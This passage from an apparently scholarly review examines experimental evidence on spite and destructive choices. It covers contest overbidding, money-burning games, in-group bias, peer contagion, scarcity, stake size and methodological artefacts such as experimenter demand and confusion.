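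Mistakes could explain why overbidding grows with group size. The bid predicted for selfish players falls from a quarter of the prize with two players to about a tenth with nine, so someone who bids at random tends to exceed it by more in a larger group.

Overbidding is also weaker in the kind of tournament that Harbring and Irlenbusch used, where the highest total of output and luck wins. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) report in *Experimental Research on Contests* that people do not always spend more than predicted in such tournaments. Winning these tournaments also takes the prize away from someone else, so a general taste for beating or harming rivals should raise spending in both kinds of competition.

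### Bids for a prize worth nothing

Experimenters can separate joy of winning from spite by making the prize worthless. Winning it takes nothing from the rival, so a spiteful player has no reason to bid, while someone who enjoys winning may still bid.

In *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests* (Sheremeta, 2010), participants played 30 rounds of a four-player contest for a prize of 120. They then bid once for a prize of zero, knowing they would have to pay their bids and could win no money. More than 40 percent still bid something. Those who bid more for the zero prize had also tended to bid more for the prize of 120, with a correlation of 0.31.

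Sheremeta concludes that some people value winning itself. As he acknowledges, participants may also have bid because the experimenter asked them to, and people who misjudge their bids for a real prize may also misjudge them for a worthless one. But the result is hard to count as evidence of spite, because bidding for nothing only lowers the bidder's own earnings, making it a poor choice for someone who wanted to end up richer than the others.

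People's messages while deciding also suggest that winning matters to them. Bruner, Cox and colleagues, in *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, had pairs of participants send each other suggested bids and messages. The best predictors of overbidding were messages that emphasised winning and beliefs about how much others would bid. The second result is hard to explain by careful calculation, because in the two-player contest with a prize of 16, a selfish player should never bid more than 4, whatever the rival does. People who bid high because they expect high bids may be matching their rivals without working out whether doing so is worthwhile.

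### Mistakes

Errors in these contests push the average bid above the selfish prediction. If the prize is 16 and people can bid any whole number from 1 to 16, random bids average 8.5, more than twice that prediction. Completely confused bidders would therefore seem to have a strong wish to win or to harm others.

In a 2011 experiment that Sheremeta describes in his review, four players competed for a prize of 120, for which purely selfish players would each bid 22.5. Some could bid up to 60 and others only up to 40, so random bids would average 30 and 20 respectively. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0. Both limits left room to bid somewhat more than 22.5, so if spite or joy of winning had been the main cause of overbidding, the average should have stayed above 22.5 under the lower limit too.

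The higher limit also gave participants more money, which might have made them readier to spend it. Mistakes may not fully explain the effect of having more to bid with. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, revisit analyses of 30 contests in which overbidding first rises and then falls as the endowment grows relative to the prize, whereas random bidding would predict a continued rise.

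In *Behavioral Variation in Tullock Contests* (2014), Masiliunas, Mengel and Reiss tested the role of mistakes by making the game easier. Two players competed for a prize of 16, so the selfish bid was 4. In some conditions, the players shared the prize in proportion to their bids, which removed the lottery but left the expected payoffs unchanged. In others, the opponent was a computer whose bid participants knew in advance. The table covers paid rounds in the second half of the experiment, when participants had had time to learn. A "best reply" is the bid that would earn the most against the opponent's actual bid.

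| Opponent | How the prize was awarded | Bids above 4 | Best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Lottery | 60% | 7% |
| Person | Shared | 63% | 12% |
| Computer, bid known | Lottery | 51% | 23% |
| Computer, bid known | Shared | 16% | 65% |

In the standard game, participants chose the best reply about as often as if they had picked numbers at random. If people overbid for the joy of winning, sharing the prize should reduce bids, because nobody wins outright. It should not affect spiteful bidders, since a higher bid still takes money from the rival. With human opponents, sharing did not significantly change how often people bid above 4, which is evidence against joy of winning as the main cause here. Other experiments that Sheremeta reviews found less overbidding when players shared the prize, so the question is not settled.

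The third row is harder to explain by spite. Half of the bids against a computer were above 4, even though a computer has no earnings to lose. Most of these high bids disappeared in the version without a lottery. Among participants who faced the computer in the lottery version, those who scored higher on a numeracy test tended to bid closer to the best reply.

To test whether the low rate of overbidding in the last row resulted from having nobody to harm, Masiliunas and colleagues replaced the computer with people who could choose only the order of a fixed set of bids. The comparison between conditions gave the same result. They also simulated populations with many mixtures of attitudes to risk, to winning and to other people's payoffs. None of these populations reproduced the wide spread of bids in the standard game, although Masiliunas and colleagues accept that some preferences could explain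 why bids are too high on average.

Bids alone cannot identify spite, so the better evidence comes from measuring people's attitudes separately. Balafoutas and colleagues, whose work Sheremeta reviews, classified participants by their choices between divisions of money. Spiteful participants worked significantly harder in a later contest, but so did those who disliked inequality. Mago and colleagues found that people bid less when they could see photographs of their opponents. Photographs do not make it easier to work out the best bid, so at least some overbidding seems to depend on how people feel about their opponents.

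## How group membership, peers and scarcity change destructive choice

How people feel about an opponent often depends on the opponent's group. Experimenters can test this well by randomly assigning participants to face an insider or an outsider. The evidence about hardship is weaker because experimenters can't randomize who lives through a war or a drought.

### Punishing on behalf of one's own group

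Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) ran the third-party punishment game with two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. The first player divided 10 kina, the local currency, between themselves and the second, and the third player could spend 1 or 2 of their own 5 kina to fine the first. Participants knew which group each of the other two players came from, but not who they were.

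Third players protected victims from their own group much more than victims from the other group, whichever group the first player came from. The fines therefore seem to reflect loyalty to the victim more than hatred of the other group, since someone who only wanted outsiders to lose money should have fined a stingy outsider just as readily when the victim was also an outsider. Still, people who avenge a fellow member may also want the offender to suffer. First players expected third players from their own group to be lenient, and they broke the sharing norm more often when the third player judging them was from their group.

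### Ethnic and political targets

In a destruction game, the target has not treated anyone unfairly, so a difference in how players treat two groups is better evidence of hostility. In *Social contagion of ethnic hostility*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2018) studied 327 adolescents from the majority population in Eastern Slovakia, a region with a history of animosity towards the Roma minority. Two players had 2 euros each, and each could pay 20 cents to destroy 1 euro of the other's. The experimenters signalled the other player's ethnicity with a list of 20 possible opponents' names, which were either typical Roma names or typical majority names. Pupils decided in groups of three classmates, one after another and in view of each other. One of the three decisions, picked at random, counted for the whole group.

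The table gives the percentage of pupils who destroyed money after seeing what their classmates did.

| What the pupil had seen | Roma target | Majority target |
|---|---|---|
| One classmate, who did not destroy | 19% | 23% |
| One classmate, who destroyed | 77% | 51% |
| Two classmates, at least one of whom did not destroy | 18% | 29% |
| Two classmates, who both destroyed | 88% | 67% |

Pupils who went first, without seeing a classmate's choice, treated the two ethnic groups about the same. Pupils who had seen a classmate choose peacefully destroyed less than those who went first, and the reduction was similar for both groups. Pupils who had seen a classmate choose destructively destroyed more than those who went first only when the target was Roma.

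The groups of three and the order of decisions were random, so the design supports the claim that classmates' behaviour caused the difference. The size of the effect is less certain because only about 109 pupils decided second, so the 77 percent figure comes from a few dozen people at most.

The pupils' motives are also unclear. They may have learned what their classmates considered acceptable, or wanted to go along with them. The opponent could destroy money too, so pupils might also have taken a classmate's attack as a warning about the people on the list.

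A follow-up study suggests that ideas about what is acceptable played a part. Another 204 adolescents from the region rated how socially appropriate it was to destroy money, and earned more if they matched the most common rating at their school. Most rated it inappropriate, and they were no more tolerant of it when the target was Roma. But if a peer had already destroyed money, the share who called it appropriate to do the same rose by 11 percentage points for Roma targets and hardly changed for majority targets.

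Hostility between groups can also outlast a war. Chuah and colleagues (2019), whose work Jeon and Mago review, ran one-shot games between Acehnese and Javanese people in Indonesia after the civil conflict of 1976 to 2005. Participants who had experienced the conflict were more likely to destroy the other player's money, particularly when that player belonged to the other ethnic group. Among these participants, women tended to destroy outsiders' money more than men did. This is weaker evidence of cause than the Slovak experiment because the researchers did not control who experienced the conflict. People who saw more of it may already have differed from the others, for example in where they lived or how poor they were.

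In the United States, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) let more than 400 people reduce a passive stranger's income at no cost. The researchers varied what participants knew about the stranger's income and party, and the destruction rate of about 11 percent reported earlier comes from those who knew neither. Learning the stranger's party raised destruction among supporters of both parties. Democrats responded strongly to party whatever the incomes were, while Republicans responded to it only when they did not know the stranger's income. Unequal incomes also increased destruction, mainly among Republicans. Republicans may have used party to guess the stranger's income when they did not know it.

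Mill and Morgan (2020), in *The cost of a divided America*, found that supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton destroyed significantly more when the other person supported the opposing candidate. Clinton voters accounted for most of this difference. According to Jeon and Mago, Trump voters were more spiteful in general but did not discriminate. The University of Mannheim's *Political Polarization Leads to Destructive Behavior* reports a 15 percent increase. If that is a relative increase, it is modest, such as a rise from 20 to 23 percent.

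In both American experiments, participants could harm someone without giving up their own money, so the results do not show that partisans would pay to do it. The differences between the parties are also harder to interpret than the effect of revealing the other person's politics, because the experimenters could not assign people to a party. Democrats may have reacted more strongly for some other reason, such as feeling more threatened at the time. Hall and Whitt (2024), also reviewed by Jeon and Mago, found that concern for relative status and a desire to punish explained how much Americans destroyed.

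### Favouring insiders or harming outsiders

People may destroy outsiders' money more often than insiders' because they are hostile to outsiders or because they spare insiders. Suppose they destroy an unidentified stranger's money 10 percent of the time. Rates of 10 percent for insiders and 20 percent for outsiders would show hostility, while rates of 5 and 10 percent would show only that they spare insiders. Distinguishing the two requires a condition in which participants don't know the target's group. Chowdhury and colleagues included such a condition, and destruction rose when participants knew the stranger's party, so at least part of the partisan gap seems to be hostility.

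Experiments also suggest that sorting people into groups by something trivial, such as which paintings they like, is enough to make them generous to insiders but not to make them attack outsiders. Bauer and colleagues note that people in these arbitrary groups mostly favour their own members when dividing money. But Simunovic and colleagues (2013), who ran the button game in which the first to press disables the other player, found no significant difference between attacks on insiders and outsiders. Jeon and Mago cite two later conflict experiments in which arbitrary groups made no difference either.

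Fear caused nearly all the attacks in the button game, so the result suggests that an arbitrary label does not make outsiders seem more dangerous. It is weaker evidence about spite, since hardly anyone in that game attacked a harmless player. Even real groups do not always discriminate. A large study in Kenya, which Bauer and colleagues cite, found no bias in favour of people's own ethnic group despite recent violence between groups.

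In six preregistered studies, Gershon (2023) found that people on both sides of disputes over abortion, gun rights and party politics preferred harming their own group to giving the other side even minimal support. When real money was involved, they took more than three times as much from their own group to avoid supporting the opposing one, although they thought their own group would use the money better.

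Suppose people must choose between taking 3 dollars from their own side and giving 1 dollar to the other. Taking the 3 dollars leaves their own side further behind, so neither loyalty nor a wish to be ahead explains why someone would do it. It also isn't an attack on the opponents, who lose nothing. Gershon attributes the choice to identity, because people felt that supporting the other side conflicted more with their values than taking from their own. A person can therefore be willing to pay a lot to avoid helping opponents but unwilling to pay to harm them.

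### Deciding as part of a group

Being in a group can also make people more destructive by hiding what each member did. Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*, tested this with 795 Slovak university students. Each player had 10 euros and could pay 50 cents to destroy 5 euros of an opponent's money. The main results are students' choices for the case where the opponent had destroyed nothing, which fear, revenge and dislike of inequality cannot explain.

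Of the students who decided alone, 4 percent destroyed money. Others were matched with two unknown students from another session, and one member's decision, picked at random, counted for the whole group without anyone learning whose it was. Of these students, 13 percent destroyed money. When group members sat together and knew they would see one another's choices, 7 percent destroyed money. Afterwards, all the students formed groups of three and had four minutes to agree on a joint decision. Only 2 percent of these groups destroyed money.

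Discussion restrained the few groups that leaned towards destruction. Of the groups in which at least two of the three members had initially chosen to destroy, 89 percent decided against it. But discussion did not make students kinder in general. In a prisoner's dilemma, where taking the other side's money was profitable, joint decisions were more selfish than individual decisions made under the cover of a group. Discussion seems to have drawn attention to the most profitable choice, and destroying money was not profitable.

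Bauer and colleagues attribute the rise from 4 to 13 percent to diffused responsibility: people have fewer scruples about a nasty act when nobody in particular has to answer for it. They think students were probably not trying to please the rest of their group, because 46 percent expected both other members to be peaceful and only 7 percent expected both to be destructive. Rivalry between groups is also unlikely to explain the rise, since destruction was lower when members sat together and the group was more noticeable.

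Two later experiments with Slovak adults again compared deciding alone with deciding in a hidden group. In the second, participants could also pay to increase the other person's money, and that person could do nothing to them. The table shows the percentage who paid to destroy money.

| Participants | Alone | Hidden in a group |
|---|---|---|
| 795 students (2019) | 4% | 13% |
| 4,243 adults (2019) | 13% | 21% |
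| 1,689 adults who could also help (2022) | 3.3% | 5.2% |

Chance decided who was in a group in the experiments with students and with the adults who could help as well as destroy, so these experiments support a causal claim most directly. Assignment in the larger adult experiment was not fully random because of a misunderstanding with the survey company, although people in the two conditions did not differ significantly on any of 33 measured characteristics. The effect in the last row is small, at roughly 16 more people choosing to destroy if the two conditions were about the same size.

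The evidence that diffused responsibility is the reason is weaker, because being in a group also made it cheaper to choose destruction. Each person's choice took effect only one time in three, so a student who enjoyed choosing the nasty option paid 50 cents for it when deciding alone but only about 17 cents on average in a group. The average cost was the same when group members could see one another's choices, yet the rate of destruction was lower, which suggests that being hidden matters. But among students who played the destruction game before the prisoner's dilemma, hidden and observed groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.62).

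The 2022 experiment also had a version in which destruction was free. Being in a group could not make destruction any cheaper there, but it could still hide who chose to destroy, so diffused responsibility should have increased destruction in this version too. The increase was only 0.7 percentage points and not significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the paid version, but it gives some reason to think that price matters.

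The researchers' explanation has also changed. In *Anti-social Behavior in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues had earlier found more destruction in groups among 2,309 participants in Slovakia and Uganda. In a VoxEU summary, they wrote that diffusion of responsibility could not explain the increase. In those experiments, adolescents privately said what they wanted their group to do before a joint discussion, whereas the later experiments used hidden groups that never met. It is fairly clear that people destroy more in a hidden group, but the reason is still unsettled.

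### Examples set by strangers

Watson and colleagues tested whether spite spreads between people who never meet, as it did among classmates in Slovakia. They told online participants that either most previous players or the highest earner had raised, lowered or not changed their partner's score. A control group received no such information. Participants could then spend up to 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score, so their choices could range from −10 (most spiteful) to 10 (most generous).

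Those who learned of a spiteful example scored about 1.25 points lower than those who learned of a generous one (95 percent interval 0.3 to 2.35), but they were still generous on average. Compared with the control group, the spiteful example lowered the score by an estimated 0.36 points, with a wide margin of error, about the same as the example of doing nothing (0.35 points). It made no difference whether the example came from the majority or from the highest earner.

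Because participants were randomly assigned to these conditions, the experiment can support the causal claim that such examples reduce generosity, but not that they create spite. The Slovak pupils saw classmates they knew make real choices, and a destructive example had the largest effect when the target belonged to a disliked minority. The online participants, by contrast, read one sentence about strangers and had no reason to dislike their partner.

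### Scarcity and heat

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) ran the joy-of-destruction game with livestock herders from areas of southern Namibia with similar politics and culture but different amounts of natural resources. According to Jeon and Mago, 40 percent of herders in the low-yield areas paid to destroy, compared with 23.3 percent in the high-yield areas.

People in poorer areas might have been more afraid of each other. The table, based on figures in the same review, separates participants by whether they expected the other player to destroy their money.

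| Expected to lose money | Low-yield areas | High-yield areas |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93% destroyed | 69% destroyed |
| No | 22% destroyed | 7% destroyed |

Together with the overall rates, these percentages imply that about a quarter of participants in each kind of area expected to lose money (25 and 26 percent). Herders in the low-yield areas were therefore no more likely to expect an attack, but they were more willing to destroy whether or not they expected one. About 16 percent of all participants in the low-yield areas destroyed without expecting an attack, compared with 5 percent in the high-yield areas. This group is the most likely to include spiteful people, and it accounts for about two thirds of the difference in destruction rates between the areas.

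The comparison does not establish that scarcity caused the difference, because herders were not randomly assigned to good or bad land. The areas may have differed in other ways, such as how often neighbours had quarrelled over grazing. Even hundreds of participants would not solve this problem, because everyone in an area shares its history.

Similar comparisons elsewhere have the same weakness. Jeon and Mago describe a study by Saleh (2020) in which Syrian refugees destroyed more when their district of the camp had fewer facilities, and also when the other player lived in a different district. Nigus and colleagues (2023) found higher rates of destruction in places with better access to markets, especially where religious norms or community punishment were weak. If better market access generally makes people richer, poverty cannot be the only condition associated with destruction, though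 competition could contribute in both cases.

Following the same people over time removes some of these problems. Lohmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed Chinese university students before and after the outbreak of COVID-19. Students with more exposure to the virus became more antisocial, without a matching change in their generosity, patience or willingness to take risks. Fixed differences between students cannot explain a change over time, but other events in the worst-affected places might.

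Experimenters can control heat more easily than poverty or disease. Almås and colleagues (2025) ran destruction games at different temperatures, and Jeon and Mago report that extreme heat significantly increased destruction. Such an experiment can support a causal claim if participants are randomly assigned to temperatures. Heat also gives people no new reason to envy the other player or think that player deserves a loss. It may make them irritable, although irritable people may also expect others to be nastier.

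### After a contest

Competition can also affect how people treat each other afterward. Jauernig and colleagues (2016) had participants compete and then play a destruction game. According to Jeon and Mago, winners destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did, while both groups destroyed about the same amount of the winners' money. Envy does not explain this pattern well, because envious losers would have singled out the winners. Winners may have looked down on losers, or may have attacked first because they expected losers to be bitter. In a later experiment, Jauernig and Uhl (2019) attributed destruction under competition to both spite and fear of attack. If people win by performing better, winners may also have been more aggressive from the start. Choosing winners by lot would remove that difference.

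Grosch and Rau (2017), in *Do Discriminatory Pay Regimes Unleash Antisocial Behavior?*, compared three pay rules among 252 students, the same rules as in their 2020 study of unfair wages: a contest open to everyone, a contest that excluded a randomly chosen half of the students, and pay set by chance alone. Under each rule, half of the students earned nothing. The experimenters paired each unpaid student with a paid one, and each could destroy up to six of the other's canteen vouchers at no cost.

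When everyone could compete for the money, unpaid students destroyed no more than paid ones. When chance excluded half of the students from the contest, the excluded students destroyed significantly more than the paid ones, particularly if they had worked well enough to deserve pay. Unpaid students who deserved pay destroyed less when chance alone set everyone's pay. Being excluded from a contest therefore seems to provoke people more than losing one or going unpaid by chance alone. But no condition paid everyone the same, so the experiment cannot show how much students would have destroyed if pay had been equal.

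## Stakes, elicitation method and experimenter demand

Scarcity, group loyalty and unfair pay exist outside the laboratory, but other influences on destruction come from the experiment itself. The sums are small, the questions are unusual, and participants may have little to do except destroy someone's money. Any of these could make them look more spiteful than they are.

### Very large sums

A responder who refuses a low offer in an ordinary ultimatum game gives up only a few dollars. Raising the stakes increases both what the responder gives up by refusing and what the proposer loses. If responders would pay up to a fixed β to make the proposer lose one unit, as in the earlier calculation, multiplying every amount by 1,000 would not change their decisions, and they would refuse a fifth of a year's income as readily as a fifth of 10 dollars.

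Early experiments seemed to fit this prediction. According to Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Cameron (1995) raised the pot in Indonesia from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah and found no difference in offers or refusals. Slonim and Roth thought experiments like this might have had too little data. Their own participants, in Slovakia, played ten rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent. The pot was worth about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours of average wages.

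In the first round, refusal rates for offers below half the pot did not differ significantly between the three pot sizes, but there were only 49 such offers. Over all ten rounds, responders refused 17.1 percent of offers from the smallest pot, 12.1 percent from the middle one and 8.8 percent from the largest. For offers of 40 to 44.5 percent of the pot, the rates were 23.7, 12.5 and 4.9 percent. Refusing one of these offers cost the responder about an hour's wages with the smallest pot and about 26 hours' wages with the largest.

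Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, varied the pot by a factor of 1,000 in Indian villages. They designed the game to encourage low offers because they expected too few otherwise. Refusals approached zero as the pot grew. According to a 2015 blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, responders refused more than a quarter of offers when the pot was worth about a month's income, but only one of 24 when it was worth about a year's income. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since a true refusal rate of a quarter would produce one refusal or none in 24 offers only about 1 percent of the time. Proposers also offered smaller shares as the pot grew, which should have made refusals more common.

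So people will give up a lot to make a greedy proposer lose money, but there is a limit. We would expect a limit if their satisfaction hardly grows with the damage, like the α term in Jeon and Mago's utility function, because a large enough sum will outweigh it. A fixed β does not predict a limit. This is evidence against a simple appetite for the other person's loss, but it does not identify the motive, since there may also be a limit to what people will give up out of anger or a commitment to fairness. Most of the destruction games described earlier used sums of a few euros, so they provide little evidence about how many people would give up a month's pay to ruin a stranger.

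### Imagined money

Some researchers avoid the cost of high stakes by asking people to imagine the money. Masclet and Rebière (2023), in *Comparing Real and Hypothetical Incentives in Giving and Money Burning Experiments*, compared real and imagined money in a money-burning game and two giving games. Changes in the price or the starting amounts shifted decisions in the same direction whether the money was real or imagined, but the sizes of the effects differed. *Do Real Stakes Always Matter?*, which seems to describe the same experiment, reports significant differences in size for most decisions among adult professionals in continuing education. According to Jeon and Mago, people destroyed slightly less when the money was real.

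*Imagine being a nice guy* (Bühren and Kundt, 2015) found more spite with real money than with imagined money. In the study, 150 students in Hamburg made three choices between two ways of dividing money with another person. In one choice, students kept 50 cents either way and decided whether the other person got 50 cents or nothing. Students were classed as spiteful if they chose the worse division for the other person all three times. Only 1 of 69 students did so with imagined money, compared with 8 of 80 with real money. This is a loose measure of spite, because harming the other person cost students nothing in two of the choices and earned them money in the third. The comparison also rests on only nine students who were classed as spiteful.

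Imagined money may make people look fairer because a fair answer costs them nothing. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, studied 1,195 people online and found that hypothetical answers clustered around an even split. Many participants misunderstood the instructions about hypothetical payment, so some may have thought the money was real. Together, these experiments suggest that studies using imagined money can identify what makes people more or less destructive, but not how many people would destroy real money.

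### How a meta-regression compares methods

Few experimenters vary their own methods, so most of the evidence on method comes from comparing studies. Karakostas and colleagues did this with a meta-regression, a regression in which each data point is a whole treatment instead of a person. For treatment i, it has the form

rateᵢ = a + b₁x₁ᵢ + b₂x₂ᵢ + … + uᵢ + eᵢ.

Each x is one feature of the treatment, coded, for example, as 1 if it used the strategy method and 0 if it did not. The matching b estimates how much that feature changes destruction when the other listed features stay the same. The e term is sampling error, which is smaller in treatments with more people. The u term covers everything else that makes the true rate in a treatment unusually high or low.

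In such a model, a treatment's weight is 1/(s² + τ²), where s² is its sampling variance and τ² is the variance of u. For the overall frequency of destruction, Karakostas and colleagues estimate τ² at about 0.05, so true rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points around an average of 29 percent. Their confidence interval of 27 to 32 percent applies only to that average, and the rate in a new experiment could easily be 10 or 50 percent. With so much variation, sample size hardly affects the weights. If 30 percent of people destroy, a treatment with 500 participants gets only about 7 percent more weight than one with 50.

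The table gives the estimates in percentage points. "How often" is the frequency of destruction, and "how much" is the share of the maximum that people destroyed. The last two columns cover only money-burning and joy-of-destruction games. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

| Feature of the study | How often, all games | How much, all games | How often, destruction games | How much, destruction games |
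|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy method | +5.5 | +9.0* | +1.5 | +11.0* |
| Field instead of laboratory | +15.3* | +15.4* | +20.1* | +8.6* |
| Online instead of laboratory | +8.4 | +12.8* | +16.5* | +13.4* |
| Each person sees one condition only | −1.1 | +5.0 | +11.6* | +8.5 |
| One-shot instead of repeated | −4.1 | +3.9 | +13.2* | +8.1* |
| Destruction costs something | −2.3 | −2.9 | −6.3* | −1.1 |
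| Published | −3.2 | −7.5* | −5.8* | −10.6* |

The strategy method clearly raises the amount destroyed, but the evidence that it makes destruction more frequent is weak. The method may matter more in ultimatum games, where it makes refusals more common, probably including refusals of very generous offers.

Participants in destruction games destroyed less often in within-subject designs, where each person goes through several conditions. Karakostas and colleagues suggest that seeing several versions of the task leads participants to infer that they are not supposed to destroy. Only about a tenth of the treatments used such a design, and the effect on frequency disappears when all games are included.

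The results for cost and repetition also depend on which games are included. In destruction games, people destroyed less often when they had to pay, which fits the idea that some people would harm a stranger only if it were free. Pricing schemes varied too much to be classified more finely than "free" or "costly", so the analysis cannot show how people respond to higher prices. People also destroyed more in one-shot games than in repeated ones.

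Rates of destruction are higher in field and online experiments than in the laboratory, which suggests that the laboratory setting does not cause the destruction. But field experimenters often recruit farmers, herders or refugees, sometimes because they suspect that hardship or conflict has made these groups more hostile. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the setting with differences between participants. Online participants may also be more likely to doubt that the other person exists, which would make destruction easier.

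Published studies reported less nastiness than unpublished ones, which is some evidence that journals do not favour papers that report a lot of it. But only 18 of the 95 studies were unpublished, and all 18 were papers that someone had written and circulated. Any experiment that found no destruction and was never written up is missing from both groups.

These estimates are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because nobody assigned methods to studies at random. Treatments from the same study are also not independent. The model for all games has 26 predictors, so about one would pass the 5 percent threshold by chance even if none mattered. Some results depend heavily on which studies are included. For example, the estimated effect of one-shot play on frequency is −4.1 points in one column of the table and +13.2 in another. The estimates for field and online settings are more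 consistent.

### When the only action is to destroy

Participants use the options available to them as a clue to what an experiment is about. List (2007) and Bardsley (2008) tested this in the dictator game by letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it. Dictators were less generous when they could also take. Much of the giving in the standard game may therefore reflect a sense that one is supposed to give, and participants in a game that only allows destruction could similarly feel that they are supposed to destroy.

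The Slovak experiments described earlier are consistent with this. Among adults deciding alone, 13 percent destroyed money when that was the only way to affect the other person, compared with 3.3 percent in a later sample that could also help. The samples also differed in other ways, including whether the other person could destroy anything, so the option to help may explain only part of the gap.

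Müller and colleagues (2022), whose work Jeon and Mago review, described destruction as paying to reduce an endowment that belonged to the whole group. Almost nobody destroyed anything when the experimenters emphasised joint ownership. The price may have contributed, because a destroyer lost as much as each of the others and so could not get ahead. The earlier finding that a parallel activity reduces destruction comes from the same study. Boredom cannot fully explain destruction, however, because Sadrieh and Schröder (2016), cited by Karakostas and colleagues, tried to control for the wish to do something and still found destruction.

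Wording can also change whom people harm. Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011), in *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, varied how much the decider and the victim started with. People burned money even when they were already ahead, and were especially likely to do so when both had the same amount. These patterns reversed when the experimenters described equivalent choices as creating money instead of destroying it. Someone who cared only about the final amounts would choose the same way under both descriptions, so a result that holds under only one is poor evidence of a stable wish to see others worse off.

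Stronger hints can have large effects. In a study by Karakostas and Zizzo (2016), an authority put pressure on participants to destroy. In the meta-regression, such pressure raises the frequency of destruction by about 23 percentage points, but this estimate rests almost entirely on that one study. Hints can also reduce destruction. Blackwell and Diamond (2017), also reviewed by Jeon and Mago, found that 22 percent of participants destroyed money when there was no hugging before the game, and none did when there was. Affection may explain this, but an instruction to hug someone is also an obvious hint about how to treat them. Subtler hints may have less effect. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that religious cues increased giving in the dictator game but did not reduce destruction.

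### Who is watching

If participants destroy money to please the experimenter, they should do so most when the experimenter will know about it. In an experiment with 480 people in rural Namibia, Vorlaufer (2019) varied whether the experimenter would know, and Jeon and Mago report the results.

| Who could learn what a participant did | Share who destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nobody, not even the experimenter | 19.4% |
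| The experimenter, but not other participants | 29.8% |
| The experimenter, whom the participant had to tell in person | 15.8% |

People destroyed least when they had to tell the experimenter in person, so they evidently did not think that destruction would make a good impression. But shame at being observed does not explain all the results, because destruction was not most common under complete anonymity. Vorlaufer concludes that researchers do not need complete anonymity to study destruction.

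### A stricter test

Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, addressed several of these problems in one experiment. Their 300 Czech and Slovak students first took part in a different experiment, so that the money-burning task would not look like the sole purpose of the session. Each student then decided four times whether to burn 30 Czech crowns of a partner's money, at no cost to themselves. In the standard game, both partners had 60 crowns and decided at the same time. The next two decisions used the strategy method. Students chose whether to burn a new partner's money if that partner had burned in the standard game, and whether to do so if the partner had not. In the last decision, students had only 30 crowns and could burn 30 of the 60 held by a partner who could do nothing.

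Students who burned every time counted as spiteful, and those who burned only in response to burning counted as reciprocal. Students who burned in response to burning and also burned the richer, inactive partner's money counted as inequality-averse, since they seemed to want equal payoffs whatever the partner had done.

| Type | Share of all students | Share of those who burned in the standard game |
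|---|---|---|
| Never burns | 45.3% | none |
| Reciprocal | 45% | 57.7% |
| Inequality-averse | 6% | 7.7% |
| Spiteful | 1.7% | 19.2% |
| Inconsistent | 2% | 15.4% |

Only five students (1.7 percent) were spiteful by this standard, even though burning was free. Around 8 percent burned the money of a richer, inactive partner, which is close to the roughly 10 percent who destroy money in several one-sided games. Most of that 8 percent did not burn the money of an equally rich partner who had refrained from burning, so some of the destruction in one-sided games may depend on the victim being richer, at least when participants know who has more. But a partner who has just declined to burn anyone's money has given people a reason to be kind, so the share who would burn the money of a stranger they know nothing about may be higher than 1.7 percent.

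Only 8.6 percent of students burned in the standard game, but about half said they would burn if their partner had. The size of this reciprocal group should be interpreted with some caution, because the strategy method asked students to consider a provocation that few of them would have met, and they could answer angrily for free. Staněk and colleagues do not regard these students as antisocial, since they would leave a peaceful partner alone, but some of them may have been vengeful.

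The experiment also weakens Abbink and Herrmann's finding that participants destroy much more when the loss could be blamed on chance. Staněk and colleagues found no significant difference between their open and hidden treatments, although their sample gave them a 93 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the original one. The pooled studies had also shown no clear effect of observation by the victim. These results cast doubt on the idea that many people are nasty as soon as they can hide it, at least for students playing for small sums.

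### Confusion

Mistakes matter most when the behaviour being studied is rare. If nobody were spiteful but 10 percent of participants chose at random between destroying and doing nothing, 5 percent would destroy, which is more than the 4 percent of Slovak students who paid to destroy when deciding alone. A low rate of destruction in a single choice is therefore weak evidence of spite unless the experimenter has checked that participants understood the task.

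Repeated choices help to separate spite from mistakes. In the experiment by Staněk and colleagues, someone choosing at random would have had a one in 16 chance of burning all four times, as the five spiteful students did, and at least a one in two chance of choosing inconsistently. Only six students were inconsistent, so random choice probably explains no more than about one of the five spiteful ones. The spiteful students also scored lower than the others on an empathy questionnaire, which would be surprising if they had merely misread the screen. Four of the 26 students who burned in the standard game were inconsistent, so a study that used only that game would have counted almost as many confused people as spiteful ones.

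The most reliable results come from experiments that use real money and compare people who face the same options. The effect of unfair pay rules and the lower rate of attacks when nobody poses a threat both meet that standard. Estimates of how many people would harm a peaceful stranger are less reliable, and should probably be lowered from about 10% to the few percent found when experimenters rule out envy and confusion.

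### Harm outside the laboratory

Karakostas and colleagues regard the higher rates in field experiments as support for the view that laboratory results apply elsewhere. But field experiments usually run the same kind of game in a village. Participants still make a short, private decision about money the experimenter provided, so a high rate does not show that they harm their neighbours in everyday life.

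Jeon and Mago report that Kebede and Zizzo (2015) found an association between money burning by Ethiopian farmers and lower adoption of agricultural innovations. One possible reason is that farmers avoid getting ahead where they expect neighbours to resent it. The association suggests that burning in the game reflects something about the community outside it, but adopting fewer innovations is not itself a form of harm.

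Takahashi and Tanaka (2021), also covered in that review, used a conflict from outside the laboratory. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Japanese government asked businesses to close temporarily, and participants paid to reduce donations to businesses that had stayed open. When they learned that a business was following safety rules or risked bankruptcy, destruction returned to baseline. People seem to bring real grievances into these games and respond to excuses much as they might elsewhere, but the study did not observe participants' behavior outside the experiment.

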